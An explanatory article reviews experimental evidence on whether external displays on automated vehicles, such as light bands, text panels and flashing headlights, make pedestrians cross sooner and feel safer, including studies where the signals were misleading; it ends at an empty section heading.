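# Do external displays on automated vehicles make pedestrians cross sooner and feel safer? The experimental evidence

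## What external displays are and how their effects are tested

An external display on an automated vehicle is a light, symbol, text or sound on the outside of the vehicle that informs other road users. The message is usually about what the vehicle will do next, especially whether it will stop for someone who wants to cross the road. Researchers have called these displays external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs) since about 2016. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 620 publications on them from 2014 to 2025, of which 424 dealt with pedestrians. Waymo already runs robotaxis with light domes on the roof. Supporters expect displays to make pedestrians start crossing sooner and feel safer.

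External displays grew out of a worry that pedestrians would lose the signals they get from drivers. Drivers and pedestrians settle many crossings informally. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in *eHMI*, distinguish the formal rules of the road, which decide who has priority, from the informal ones people use when the law gives no answer or the situation is unclear. A pedestrian looks for the driver's eyes, and the driver waves or nods. Pedestrians can't rely on these signals if nobody is in the driver's seat or the person there is busy with a phone.

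Some sceptics doubt that pedestrians lose much when a car has no driver to gesture or make eye contact. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, collect the arguments on both sides. The sceptics point out that gestures are rare in today's traffic, and that people still cross even though darkness, windscreen glare or sunglasses often hide the driver's eyes. On the other side, De Winter and Dodou cite evidence that eye contact matters within a limited zone, when the car is slowing down or waiting and the pedestrian is still unsure of it. The two sides disagree about how much a pedestrian can learn from vehicle motion alone (the car's speed, distance and braking).

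### One car, one pedestrian

A pedestrian is standing at the kerb of a two-lane street 5.85 metres wide, and a car is approaching in the far lane at 50 km/h, 64 metres away. The width, speed and distance come from a virtual reality experiment to which Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) fitted a model of crossing decisions in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*. If the car keeps its speed, it will arrive in 4.6 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.31 metres per second, the pedestrian needs 4.5 seconds to reach the far kerb, so they can only just cross before the car arrives.

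People are not good at this calculation. According to the survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), they judge distance better than speed, estimating speed correctly only below about 45 km/h but distance correctly for cars doing up to 65 km/h. They usually stay on the kerb when the car is less than three seconds away. They also seem to make a systematic mistake. A car doing 25 km/h from 32 metres away would arrive at the same moment as the faster car in the example, yet pedestrians step out more often in front of the faster car because it is further away. Tian and colleagues (2022) attribute this to how an approaching object's image grows in the eye. The image grows slowly at long range, so the faster car seems less of a threat. Building on that work, Wang and colleagues suggest from their own model that the habit may be a rational way of coping with imperfect eyesight.

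Suppose the car instead yields, meaning it slows down and stops so that the pedestrian can cross. It brakes evenly from the same point and stops four metres short of the crossing, which takes 8.6 seconds. After one second it has slowed from 50 km/h to 44 km/h and is less than a metre behind where it would have been without braking. Nobody could reliably see that difference from 50 metres away. After two seconds it has slowed to 38 km/h and is about three metres behind.

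A car's movement becomes easier to read as it gets closer. Pedestrians take a low speed at short range as a sign that the car is yielding, and they cross more readily when it stops well back from the crossing than when it stops close to it. As a result, people mostly cross while the car is still far away or wait until it has nearly stopped, a pattern that *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) describes as common across earlier studies. Displays are meant to help pedestrians between those two points, when few people cross.

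### What the displays look like and what they mean

In *Taming the eHMI jungle*, Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020) classified 70 designs from companies and universities. Forty-eight used abstract light, 20 used symbols, 20 used sound and 16 used text, and many combined these. Twelve projected something onto the road.

The typical light design is a light band, a strip of lamps that glows, pulses or moves. Lee and colleagues tested a cyan band around the windscreen that pulsed once every two and a half seconds while the car braked. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, describe another, along the top of the windscreen. Its middle lamps stay lit while the car drives itself, the light spreads outwards when the car is about to yield, and it shrinks back to the middle before the car sets off again. Abstract light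 works in any language, but pedestrians have to learn what the signals mean.

Pedestrians don't have to learn what a text display means, provided they can read the language and are close enough to make out the words. The American company Drive.ai put "Waiting for you to cross" on panels along the sides of its cars. Designers often borrow symbols from traffic lights or faces, like the smile that the Swedish firm Semcon lit up on the front of a car. Sound ranges from spoken words such as "stopping" to the ticking of a pedestrian signal. It reaches people who cannot see the car, but is hard to hear on a noisy street. Projection draws a crosswalk or the car's intended path on the asphalt. One design in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* combined symbols, text and projection. The grille showed a red pedestrian while the car drove and a hand in an amber square while it slowed.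 Once the car had stopped, the grille showed a green pedestrian with the French for "Please cross", and lamps projected a crosswalk onto the street.

The same three messages recur in the experiments, whatever the hardware, and *External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020) examined all of them. A status message means "I am driving automatically" and explains the absence of a driver. An intent message means "I am yielding". A detection message means "I have seen you", which can be mistaken for a promise to yield, but a car can detect a pedestrian and still keep its speed. Designers have favoured intent messages. Of the 70 designs in Dey and colleagues' collection, 45 signalled yielding and 16 had a separate signal for automated driving.

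De Winter and Dodou report that current standards and many human-factors experts advise against displays that give pedestrians an instruction, such as "WALK", rather than state the car's intent. The car's system has information about its own plans but may not detect a second car coming the other way, and the wrong pedestrian may act on the instruction. However, a pedestrian who sees a statement of intent such as "I am yielding" may well take it as an invitation to cross.

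The timing of a display matters as much as its wording. A display's onset is the moment it changes, which can be before, at or after the start of braking. In the street above, a light that changes when the brakes engage immediately shows the pedestrian that the car is stopping, which its movement would reveal only after two seconds or more. A light that changes earlier gives information that is not in the movement at all, because the car has planned to stop but has not started braking. This is the first of de Winter and Dodou's five arguments for displays. On this argument, a display is useful because it adds information that traffic between humans never had, not because it replaces the driver's nod.

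### Three kinds of trial

Most experiments take place in virtual reality. Participants either wear a headset or stand in a CAVE simulator, a room whose walls and floor show the street. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* describes a well-known one at the University of Leeds, which measures nine metres by four and has projections on three walls and the floor, so a person can walk across a life-sized lane. In the headset data that Wang and colleagues used, participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and the virtual scene then moved them over the road. Lee and colleagues had participants walk in their headset trials. Using a button removes differences in how quickly people start walking, which is useful for studying perception, but participants don't have to physically commit to crossing.

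Virtual reality lets researchers repeat a vehicle's approach exactly, with the same braking each time, and change only the display. They can also test misleading displays without putting participants at risk of being hit. However, the experience is less realistic than crossing a real road, because the simulated street is usually quiet, there is little to distract participants, and they know the car can't hurt them.

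In a hidden-driver trial, or Wizard of Oz trial, a person secretly drives a real vehicle that participants take to be automated. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Ghost driver*, dressed the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat and fixed sensors, cameras and decals to the outside of the car. The disguise convinced more than 80% of participants. The same group then used the method at a crosswalk and a traffic circle, where 67 people encountered the car (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Ghost Driver*).

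In a hidden-driver trial, the car is real, and so are the weather and the other traffic if the trial is on a public road. But a human driver will not brake identically every time, and some participants realise that someone is driving. Safety also limits what participants may do. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving*, a 2020 experiment that compared a hidden-driver set-up with virtual reality and video, let participants walk across the virtual street but not in front of the real car. A real-car trial can therefore record a stated intention to cross, while a simulator records actual steps.

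Trials with a vehicle that drives itself need no deception. The software that decides to stop can also switch the display, so the test includes the delays and hesitations of a working system. This also gives experimenters less control over each approach. Rules may require a safety driver on board, even though the trial is meant to study a vehicle without a driver. Most such tests have taken place away from ordinary traffic. Rouchitsas and Alm wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet evaluated a fully working prototype in ordinary traffic, and in 2022 de Winter and Dodou found that studies with real vehicles took place mainly in car parks, on test tracks and on roads with restricted access. In 2025 Tran and colleagues counted ten studies set where automated vehicles were already operating. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024)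 made a rare direct comparison by testing the same crossing on a real street and in a virtual reality headset.

### Measuring a crossing

The two most common measures are crossing initiation time and perceived safety. Crossing initiation time is the time from a starting event until the pedestrian starts to cross. Trials use different starting events, such as the moment the vehicle starts to brake or the moment the previous car has passed. Perceived safety is how safe pedestrians say or signal they feel, either on a questionnaire after the crossing or with a button or slider during it.

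Most trials are within-participant, meaning each person encounters every version of the car, with and without the display. This keeps a group that happens to be cautious from distorting the result. Because people also learn as they go, researchers vary the order. Lee and colleagues, for instance, gave each of their 30 participants three blocks of 30 crossings, one block per display condition, and rotated the order of the blocks between participants.

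By the usual convention, a difference between conditions is statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the display had no effect. Significance does not measure the size of the difference, which could be a tenth of a second or three seconds. Partial eta squared measures size on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, leaving out variation explained by other factors. The same difference in seconds tends to produce a larger value in a within-participant design than in a trial with separate groups, because the within-participant design removes stable differences between people from the unexplained variation.

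Even a large and significant drop in crossing initiation time is mainly a gain in efficiency. In the earlier example, the car takes 8.6 seconds to brake to a halt, and a pedestrian who waits for the full stop leaves the kerb only then. If a display leads the same pedestrian to leave after two seconds, the crossing starts more than six seconds earlier and ends with the car seven to eight metres away, travelling at about 12 km/h. The car may then not have to stop at all.

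Suppose instead that the display comes on and the car does not brake. The pedestrian steps out after two seconds, as before. When the car reaches the crossing, still at 50 km/h, the pedestrian has covered 3.4 metres and is in its lane. The crossing initiation time is the same in both cases, but an earlier start improves safety only if the vehicle yields. A high score for perceived safety is also good only if the vehicle yields, because feeling safe in front of a car that isn't yielding is dangerous.

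When a car does not yield and the gap is just wide enough, the safe choices are to stay put or go at once. Starting to cross quickly may therefore reflect good judgement rather than misplaced trust. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment with both yielding and non-yielding cars. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the car slowed for a red light beyond the pedestrian in one approach in five, with the same display as when it yielded.

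## The Delft and Munich headset experiment of 2019

Five years before that experiment, de Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External human-machine interfaces on automated vehicles*, showed the same participants both yielding and non-yielding cars. The team, from Delft University of Technology and the Technical University of Munich, thought a good display should make people feel safe to cross when a car was stopping and leave them wary when it was not. At every point of the car's approach, they recorded whether each person felt safe, but they did not time when the person started to cross.

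Twenty-eight people, with an average age of 24.6, put on a headset and stood at the edge of a virtual two-lane street. Cars came round a corner about 90 metres to their left and drove towards them at 50 km/h. The team left out a zebra crossing because German drivers must stop at one for a waiting pedestrian, and participants were meant to be unsure what a car would do. A yielding car began to brake 35 metres away, slowed at 3.5 m/s² and stopped 7.5 metres short of the participant about four seconds later. It braked more than twice as hard as the car in the earlier example, so its movement showed sooner that it was yielding. It stood for 3.5 seconds and then drove off.

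The team compared cars without a display to cars with one of four displays, each of which had a non-yielding and a yielding state:

- Front brake lights glowed green while the car kept its speed and light cyan when it yielded.
- A light bar, which the team called Knightrider, swept from left to right about every half-second when the car yielded.
- A face on the front of the car smiled when the car yielded.
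- A text panel changed from DON'T WALK to WALK, an instruction of the kind that current standards advise against.

When a car yielded, its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. The change at 50 metres came 1.1 seconds before the car began braking, the one at 35 metres coincided with the start of braking, and the one at 20 metres came about 1.3 seconds after it, when the car had slowed to 34 km/h. The experiment also varied the size of the car, using a Smart, a BMW sports car and a Ford pickup truck.

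Each participant saw about 340 cars in half an hour, in 45 waves of seven or eight. The team analysed one yielding car and one non-yielding car in each wave, and the rest were filler traffic. The display changed every nine waves, in an order that varied between participants. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross, and the feel-safe percentage is the share of the measured period during which they held it. For a yielding car, that period was the 8.42 seconds from when the car was 50 metres away until it drove off again. For a non-yielding car, it was the 3.62 seconds the car took to cover the same 50 metres.

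### Yielding cars

Without a display, about half the participants held the button when the car was 50 metres away. The share fell below 10% at around 20 metres and rose again once the car was clearly coming to a stop. This is the familiar pattern of people crossing early or waiting until the car has nearly stopped, and the displays mostly raised the share at the distances in between. At 20 metres, between 1 and 5 of the 28 participants felt safe with no display or a late one, compared with between 11 and 20 with an early or intermediate onset. The late display only changed at 20 metres, so nobody had yet had time to react to it.

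| Display | Feel-safe percentage, yielding | Feel-safe percentage, non-yielding | Significant rise from first to ninth encounter | Felt safe on seeing a picture of the yielding state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 18.9 | No | 3 of 28 (no display to change) |
| Front brake lights | 74.0 | 18.5 | Yes | 18 of 28 |
| Knightrider | 74.4 | 16.7 | Yes | 17 of 28 |
| Smiley | 74.8 | 16.8 | Yes | 22 of 28 |
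| Text (WALK) | 76.2 | 20.1 | No | 27 of 28 |

All four displays raised the feel-safe percentage for yielding cars by roughly nine to eleven points, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Partial eta squared for display type, with no display counted as a type, was .375. The gain amounts to somewhat less than a second of feeling safe, but this average does not show when the gain occurred. The car was standing still for more than 40% of the period the team counted, and a display has little left to add once the car has stopped.

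In this experiment, the timing of the signal made more difference than which of the four signals the car used. The feel-safe percentage was 79.3 with the earliest onset, 75.8 when the display changed as braking began and 69.5 with the latest onset (partial eta squared = .622). Even the late displays averaged about four points more than no display.

The choice of signal did matter the first time people saw it. In the first wave of a block, participants felt safe for longer with the text than with any other display or with none. The feel-safe percentage for the brake lights, the Knightrider bar and the smiley started low and rose over the nine encounters, while the percentage for the text started high and barely changed. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because the team made the first-wave comparisons after the fact, and with a standard correction for four comparisons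 only the difference between the text and the smiley would remain significant. But participants' later judgments of pictures are consistent with this. When asked whether they would feel safe to cross, 27 of 28 said yes to WALK and 26 said no to DON'T WALK. Seven said yes to the green lamp, which meant that the car was keeping its speed.

Twenty-three participants ranked having no display last. Among the four displays, the text was the clearest but had the worst average rank, and the smiley had the best. Participants also differed a good deal in how cautious they were, and those who were more cautious without a display tended to be more cautious with one. For yielding cars, the correlation between participants' feel-safe percentages with and without a display was .85.

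### Why the displays made no difference on non-yielding cars

For cars that kept their speed, the feel-safe percentage was between 16.7 and 20.1 with or without a display. De Clercq and colleagues describe these results as equivalent, but their test only failed to find a difference (p = .176). The experiment's design explains why displays made little difference for these cars.

A non-yielding car showed DON'T WALK or the green lamp all the way past the participant. Filler cars also showed the same display throughout, and yielding cars showed it until their signal began. Because that change could come as late as 20 metres away, participants could not tell from an unchanged display at 40 metres whether the car would stop. An unchanged display ruled out a late signal only inside 20 metres, and by then a car doing 50 km/h was 1.4 seconds away and plainly not slowing down, so the display added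 almost nothing to what participants could already see.

The null result shows that people didn't become careless merely because a car had a display. It is not evidence of how people react when a car signals "yielding" but keeps going, which experiments in Leeds tested later.

Size did affect how safe people felt around non-yielding cars. The feel-safe percentage was 20.3 for the Smart and 15.5 for the pickup, while for yielding cars the two differed by only 1.5 percentage points. *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025), a report on a virtual reality study by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), also describes large vehicles as more threatening to pedestrians.

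### Feeling safe before the car brakes

When the display came on earliest, participants were more likely to press the button before the car reached 35 metres and began to brake. The feel-safe percentage counts those presses as a gain because the researchers knew the car would stop, but the participants had only the display to judge by.

If someone steps out when the car is 35 metres away and the car does not brake, it arrives in 2.5 seconds. At the ordinary walking pace used earlier, a pedestrian needs about 2.3 seconds to cross a three-metre lane, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 seconds that any hesitation would use up.

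An early display helps pedestrians only if they act before the car's movement confirms it, so the same button presses reflect both the benefit and the risk that the car won't stop. De Clercq and colleagues count an early signal as a benefit, and it always was one in their experiment because every car whose display changed did stop.

Every wave also included a yielding car, always after the non-yielding one. Both followed the car ahead by four seconds, a longer gap than the filler cars left, so an observant participant could have guessed when a car might stop. One participant wrote afterwards that the similar gaps sometimes led them to expect a car to stop before they noticed its display. Most participants probably did not use this clue, since the feel-safe percentage without a display was the same in the ninth wave as in the first.

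Participants did not actually cross the road, and they could let go of the button at any time. They were young, and three-quarters of them were men. The virtual weather was always sunny, and no traffic came from the other direction. Three participants found the text hard to read at a distance because of the headset's low resolution, so the text display may have done worse than it would on a real car at the same distance.

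### Walking instead of pressing a button

Kooijman, Happee and de Winter (2019), in *How Do eHMIs Affect Pedestrians’ Crossing Behavior?*, addressed the most obvious of these limits later the same year. Twenty-four people wore a headset and a motion-tracking suit, and they could walk onto the virtual road as far as the third stripe of a zebra crossing. Five cars passed in a row. Participants could cross in front of the third, which either kept its speed or braked from about 30 metres away. That car had either no display, the WALK text or the front brake lights, and the display changed when the car began to brake. Participants received no explanation of the displays.

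When the third car was 20 metres behind the second and yielded, people left the kerb significantly earlier with either display than without one. When it was 30 metres behind, the displays made no significant difference to when they left. Kooijman and colleagues explain that a 20-metre gap was too dangerous to enter without some sign that the car would stop, while some people took the 30-metre gap as soon as the second car had passed. A display seems to help most when people would not cross on the basis of the gap alone. A programming error spoiled the comparison at 40 metres, so the experiment can't show whether this pattern continues at that distance.

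The effect of an early display depends on how hard the car brakes. In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*, Devi Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues (2024) varied both when the display came on and how abruptly the car braked, and tested adults and children aged 8 to 12. Both groups waited longer to enter the road when the car braked abruptly. When it braked gradually and the display came on early, both entered well before the car had stopped. This supports the 2019 button results and means that children also act on an early signal.

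### A display that says the car will not stop

De Clercq and colleagues suggested that future experiments use a display that changes to show that a car will not yield. Almeida, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such a display with 41 people wearing a headset at the University of Minho in Portugal. Each took part in 144 trials. An ordinary car passed first and an automated car followed two, three or four seconds behind, both travelling at 35 to 50 km/h. Participants pressed a button if and when they would cross between the two cars.

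In half the trials, a cyan light band on the automated car came on when the car was 35 metres away, and in the other half it stayed off. A steady light meant the car would yield, and a flashing light meant it would not. Yielding cars began to brake at 25 metres, up to a second after the light came on, and stopped five metres short. The researchers explained both signals in advance, so this experiment cannot show whether pedestrians would understand them without an explanation.

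The researchers measured crossing initiation time from the moment the rear of the first car had passed. When the automated car yielded, people started to cross half a second sooner with the display than without it. The effect was larger at short gaps. With a two-second gap at 35 km/h, the average initiation time fell from 1.74 to 0.92 seconds, but with a four-second gap at 50 km/h it fell only from 1.54 to 1.48 seconds.

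When the car did not yield, the display's flashing light made participants less likely to cross. With a three-second gap at 35 km/h, they crossed in 37% of trials without the display and 23% with it. Across all conditions, the flashing light cut the odds of crossing by about 43%. Almeida and colleagues write that the light delayed crossings, but among people who did cross, the display changed crossing initiation time by less than a hundredth of a second (p = .857). That measure leaves out anyone who stayed on the kerb because of the display, since it is recorded only for people who cross.

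The effect disappeared when the display came on too late. With a four-second gap, the automated car was still more than 35 metres away when the first car passed, so people often decided before the light came on. At 35 km/h they crossed in 65% of trials without the display and 64% with it. This is directly relevant to the null result of 2019. A display can discourage people from crossing in front of a non-yielding car if it shows something new while they are still deciding.

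Almeida and colleagues also say that perceived safety did not rise with the display, but they give little evidence for this. They asked participants how comfortable they felt crossing in front of an automated vehicle and report one average, 3.2 out of 5, rather than separate scores with and without the light.

### A display that responds to the pedestrian

In all these experiments the display changed at a fixed distance, whatever the pedestrian was doing. Sun, Shi and colleagues (*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, December 2025) built a display that comes on only when the car's and the pedestrian's intentions appear to conflict.

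The system first works out who is likely to go first. Take the point where the two paths meet. If the car will reach it in *T* seconds, and a pedestrian walking at speed *v* is a distance *d* away from it, then the pedestrian would need a constant acceleration of

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

to get there at the same moment. With the car three seconds away and the pedestrian six metres away, walking at 1.3 metres per second, this comes to about 0.5 m/s². A large positive value means that the pedestrian would have to hurry to arrive together with the car and will probably wait. A large negative value means that they will probably go first. The system does the same calculation for the car. It uses the top and bottom halves of the fraction as separate inputs to a classifier, which Sun and colleagues trained on 275 encounters from drone footage of German intersections. The classifier predicted who went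 first with about 95% accuracy.

The system then combines the two predictions into a score:

score = s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate which side of the classifier's boundaries the car and the pedestrian are on. The score is close to 1 when one party is set to go and the other to wait. It drops when both are set to wait, which leads to hesitation, or both to go, which leads to conflict. When the score is below 0.9 in either of those situations, the car displays WALK if it is yielding and DON'T WALK if it is not.

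Thirty-two people took part, wearing a headset and using a hand controller to walk. The researchers asked them to cross as quickly as they could without being hit. The automated car approached at 25 km/h while a human-driven car came from the opposite direction. When the automated car yielded, it began to brake 15 metres away and stopped after 12.5 metres. Each participant met yielding and non-yielding cars with no display, with a text display that came on at 25 metres, and with the adaptive display.

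For yielding cars, average crossing initiation time was 6.90 seconds without a display, 5.44 with the fixed one and 4.79 with the adaptive one. Sun and colleagues measured this time from when the participant first looked at the car, so these reductions are not directly comparable with the half-second reduction in Portugal. Perceived safety, rated from 0 to 10 on a questionnaire, was 6.44, 7.47 and 7.66 respectively. Each participant saw each kind of display on a yielding car only once, so the gain from the fixed WALK sign is consistent with the earlier finding that people understand the text without practice.

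The advantage of the adaptive display over the fixed one is less certain. Their perceived safety scores differ by 0.2 points, and the 0.65-second difference in crossing initiation time is only about 1.2 times its standard error, too small to be significant in the kind of test the team used. That test treated the three conditions as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each person's results across conditions might have shown a clearer difference.

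When the car did not yield, the adaptive display came on in only 17 of 32 trials, because in the others the pedestrian already seemed set to wait. Perceived safety also rose here, from 5.75 without a display to 6.84 with the fixed display and 7.33 with the adaptive one. In the 2019 experiment, feeling safe in front of a non-yielding car would have been a warning sign, because pressing the button meant "safe to cross". A questionnaire score given after the encounter can rise because someone who read DON'T WALK and stayed put has good reason to feel safer.

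The second car revealed a drawback of the displays that the 2019 experiment, with traffic from one side only, could not detect. When the automated car yielded, participants rated their attention to the surrounding traffic at 7.31 out of 10 without a display, 6.25 with the fixed display and 7.00 with the adaptive one. In the non-yielding trials, both displays left pedestrians with less time to spare in front of the human-driven car, which had no display. Sun and colleagues measured the gap between the times at which the pedestrian and the human-driven car would have reached the point where their paths met. The middle half of these gaps lay between 2 and 5 seconds with no display on the automated car, 1.4 and 3.8 seconds with the fixed display, and 1.7 and 4.5 seconds with the adaptive one.

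## The Leeds simulator experiments on misleading signals

In the Delft and Munich experiment and the ones that built on it, a car that signalled yielding always yielded, so the signal never misled pedestrians. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) let people get used to a display that worked, then switched it on for a car that kept its speed.

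Sixty students and university employees aged 18 to 35 walked across a virtual one-lane street, 4.2 metres wide, in the Leeds CAVE simulator. Each met 50 cars, one at a time, which came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. A yielding car began to brake either 43 or 33 metres away and stopped three metres short of the participant. The display was a thick white light band around the top edges of the car and the grille, which pulsed every 0.8 seconds. People in a pilot test had sometimes overlooked an earlier version, so the team made it brighter. The band came on one second before the car started to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the other half.

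In every block of 12 cars, eight yielded and four kept their speed. The band lit up on six of the yielding cars and on no others. Participants knew from the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding and that a car with an unlit band might or might not stop. In the first three blocks, they saw the band light up on 18 cars, all of which yielded. On the 37th car, the band lit up 38 metres away, but the car drove straight on. After a fourth ordinary block, the signal failed again on the 50th and last car.

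At 48 km/h a car covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds. Crossing the lane takes 3.2 seconds at an ordinary walking pace, so someone who left the kerb the moment the band came on would still have been in the lane when the car arrived.

### Before the first failure

While the band was reliable, people entered the road earlier with it than without it, and the group that saw it before the car braked entered earliest. Kaleefathullah's master's thesis on the same experiment, *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (2020), reports how far people had walked 7.5 seconds into each trial. In the third block, when the car braked from 43 metres, the early-signal group was on average 2.5 metres into the road with the band on and 0.3 metres with it off. The late-signal group averaged 1.3 metres with it on and 0.3 metres with it off.

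After each car, participants rated from 1 to 10 how risky the situation had felt and how much they trusted the vehicle. The thesis gives the averages for cars with a lit band, shown here across both braking distances:

| Stage | Perceived risk, early signal | Perceived risk, late signal | Trust, early signal | Trust, late signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 2.4 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| First failure | 8.7 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
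| Fourth block | 3.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Second failure | 7.8 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

### Who walked out when the signal was wrong

In the first three blocks, the 53 people whose data the team analysed had 636 encounters with cars that kept their speed and left the band unlit, and someone was on the road as the car passed only four times. At the first failure, when the band lit up but the car did not slow, 19 of the 53 were on the road. Nearly everyone had stopped at the kerb, and these 19 set off just after the band lit up. Some saw that the car was not slowing and stepped back.

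The article does not count all 19 as collisions. The simulated car was 1.9 metres wide on a 4.2-metre lane, so it missed people who had only just left the kerb and hit those who were more than about a metre in. The thesis uses a cruder measure, counting a crash whenever the person was anywhere between the two edges of the road. Its figure of about 30% of participants "crashing" is therefore the share who were on the road, whether or not the car hit them.

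The team excluded seven of the original 60 participants from these results because they had walked in front of more than six of the 18 cars that did not yield, which it considered unrealistic. That is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of the light, and the results for all 60 were much the same. But some pedestrians on real streets will be like the excluded man who told the researcher that he expects automated cars always to stop for him in real life, and who carried that expectation into the simulator.

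Kaleefathullah and colleagues had predicted that the early signal would mislead more people, because it trained them to act before the car's movement confirmed the signal. But at the first failure, 10 of 28 people in the early-signal group were on the road and 9 of 25 in the late-signal group, almost the same proportion. The design may have blurred the comparison. Judging by the speeds and braking distances, the early group was used to seeing the band light up when the car was about 46 or 56 metres away, and the late group when it was about 21 or 31. The failure signal came on at 38 metres, later than the early group was used to and earlier than the late group was used to.

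At the second failure, five people in the late group were on the road and nobody in the early group was, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team tentatively suggests that the early signal gave people at least a second to check that the car was slowing, and that they used this time after one bad experience. The early group did enter the road later in the fourth block than in the third, but so did the late group. The difference between the groups at the second failure is statistically significant (p = .019), but it rests on five people and needs replicating.

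When asked at the end what had helped them decide, participants rated the car's speed highest, at 4.7 out of 5, followed by its braking at 4.5. Distance and the light band both scored just above 4. Participants had experienced two failures by then, so the ranking may reflect what they learned from the failures more than what they had relied on at the start.

### Slowing for a red light

A display can also mislead when it works as intended. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that lights its band because it is stopping for another pedestrian. Lee and colleagues, a Leeds team that included four of the same researchers, tested a similar case in a headset experiment. Two cars stood at a red light 34 metres to the participant's left. Two more came from the right at 48 km/h, three seconds apart, and the participant could cross between them if that felt comfortable. As the first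 car passed the participant on its way to the queue, the second was 40 metres away and began to brake. It was usually yielding, but in one approach out of five it was only slowing to join the queue.

The two kinds of braking looked alike at first. After one second, the yielding car was travelling at about 40 km/h and the other at about 43 km/h, and their positions differed by less than half a metre. The car bound for the queue reached the participant's path 3.8 seconds after it started to brake, still moving at about 27 km/h. At a normal walking pace, only someone who set off within about half a second of the first car passing had enough time to cross.

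The car had either no display, the pulsing cyan band, or headlights that flashed three times, and it gave the same signal regardless of why it was slowing. Participants received no explanation of either signal. The headlight signal was already familiar because British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although the Highway Code does not approve of it.

| Outcome | No display | Light band | Flashing headlights |
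|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding: crossed with the car 6 to 39 m away | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Slowing for the queue: crossed with the car 6 to 39 m away | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Slowing for the queue: crossed at any distance | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Slowing for the queue: average crossing initiation time | 0.07 s | 0.07 s | 0.18 s |
| Slowing for the queue: collisions in 174 approaches | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Everyone eventually crossed in front of the yielding car because it stopped for them. The headlights got more people to cross at middle distances, where displays are supposed to be useful. They had the same effect when the car was not stopping. Across both kinds of braking, the headlights differed significantly from both the light band and no display, while the light band did no better than no display.

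Lee and colleagues conclude that the familiar signal led to early crossings, based on how far away the car was when people crossed rather than on the average crossing initiation time. The display had no significant effect on that average for yielding cars (p = .065), and the headlights made it longer for cars slowing for the queue.

The third row of the table helps to explain the longer times. The headlights led some people to cross later in front of the car that was joining the queue, but did not increase the number who crossed. Some participants probably waited to see what the second car would do, saw the flash, and went when the gap was already closing. An average increase of a tenth of a second can come from a few very late starts in front of a car that isn't going to stop.

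Five people accounted for all 14 collisions, and the team had already excluded a thirtieth participant whom the car hit in 17 of 18 approaches. The collision figures therefore reflect a minority who trusted the headlights heavily, and another sample of 30 could easily include more or fewer such people. Most participants judged the car's movement well enough to avoid being hit. Without any display, they crossed in the middle distances about twice as often in front of the yielding car as in front of the non-yielding one, partly because a yielding car spends longer at those distances.

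Participants also learned. Thirteen of the 14 collisions came in the first two of the three blocks, and nine of the eleven collisions with headlights happened on the first or second misleading approach within a block. As the trials went on, participants who saw the headlights on a yielding car waited longer before crossing. Those who crossed in front of the car that was joining the queue also began to do so sooner. Both changes make sense if the flash no longer reliably meant that the car would yield.

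### A signal has to mean something before it can mislead

In the 2020 experiment, the consent form told participants what the light band meant. The band made them cross sooner, but it also led about a third of them to step out when it was wrong. In the later experiment nobody explained the band, and it neither made participants cross sooner nor misled them. The headlights, which needed no explanation, did both. Lee and colleagues conclude that people act on a signal once they understand it, whether from instructions or from experience, and then give less attention to how the car is moving.

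Besides the difference in explanation, the 2020 band was white, bright and quick, while the later one was cyan and slow. An earlier Leeds study of the cyan band found that people could see flashing headlights from further away than the band, but did not start crossing at the point where the band became visible, which suggests that visibility is only part of the answer. Nobody has yet tested the same band on the same street, with some of its signals wrong, both with and without an explanation.

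If understanding a display creates both the benefit and the risk, a clearer display will not remove the risk, and a more literal one may not either. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, Eisele, Kraus and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of an approaching automated car whose display meant either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you". Viewers indicated when they would start to cross. Both displays worked when the car was yielding. But when the car was merely slowing down, viewers repeatedly took the braking display as a sign that it would yield. This is the same problem as with the red light in Leeds, even though the message here was true. Viewers were also quicker to notice that the car was not going to yield when either display stayed dark, an effect that, according to the paper, most earlier research had overlooked.

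Pedestrians don't always follow displays. In *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, a 2020 experiment with fixed scenes of a car at various distances, a quarter of the decisions went against the display. Some people stayed put despite a green display when the car was close, and some crossed despite a red one when it was far away. Participants could judge the car's distance but couldn't see it move. The 2020 simulator result fits with this if most people treat a display as one clue among several and a sizeable minority rely on it alone.

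### Children and late signals

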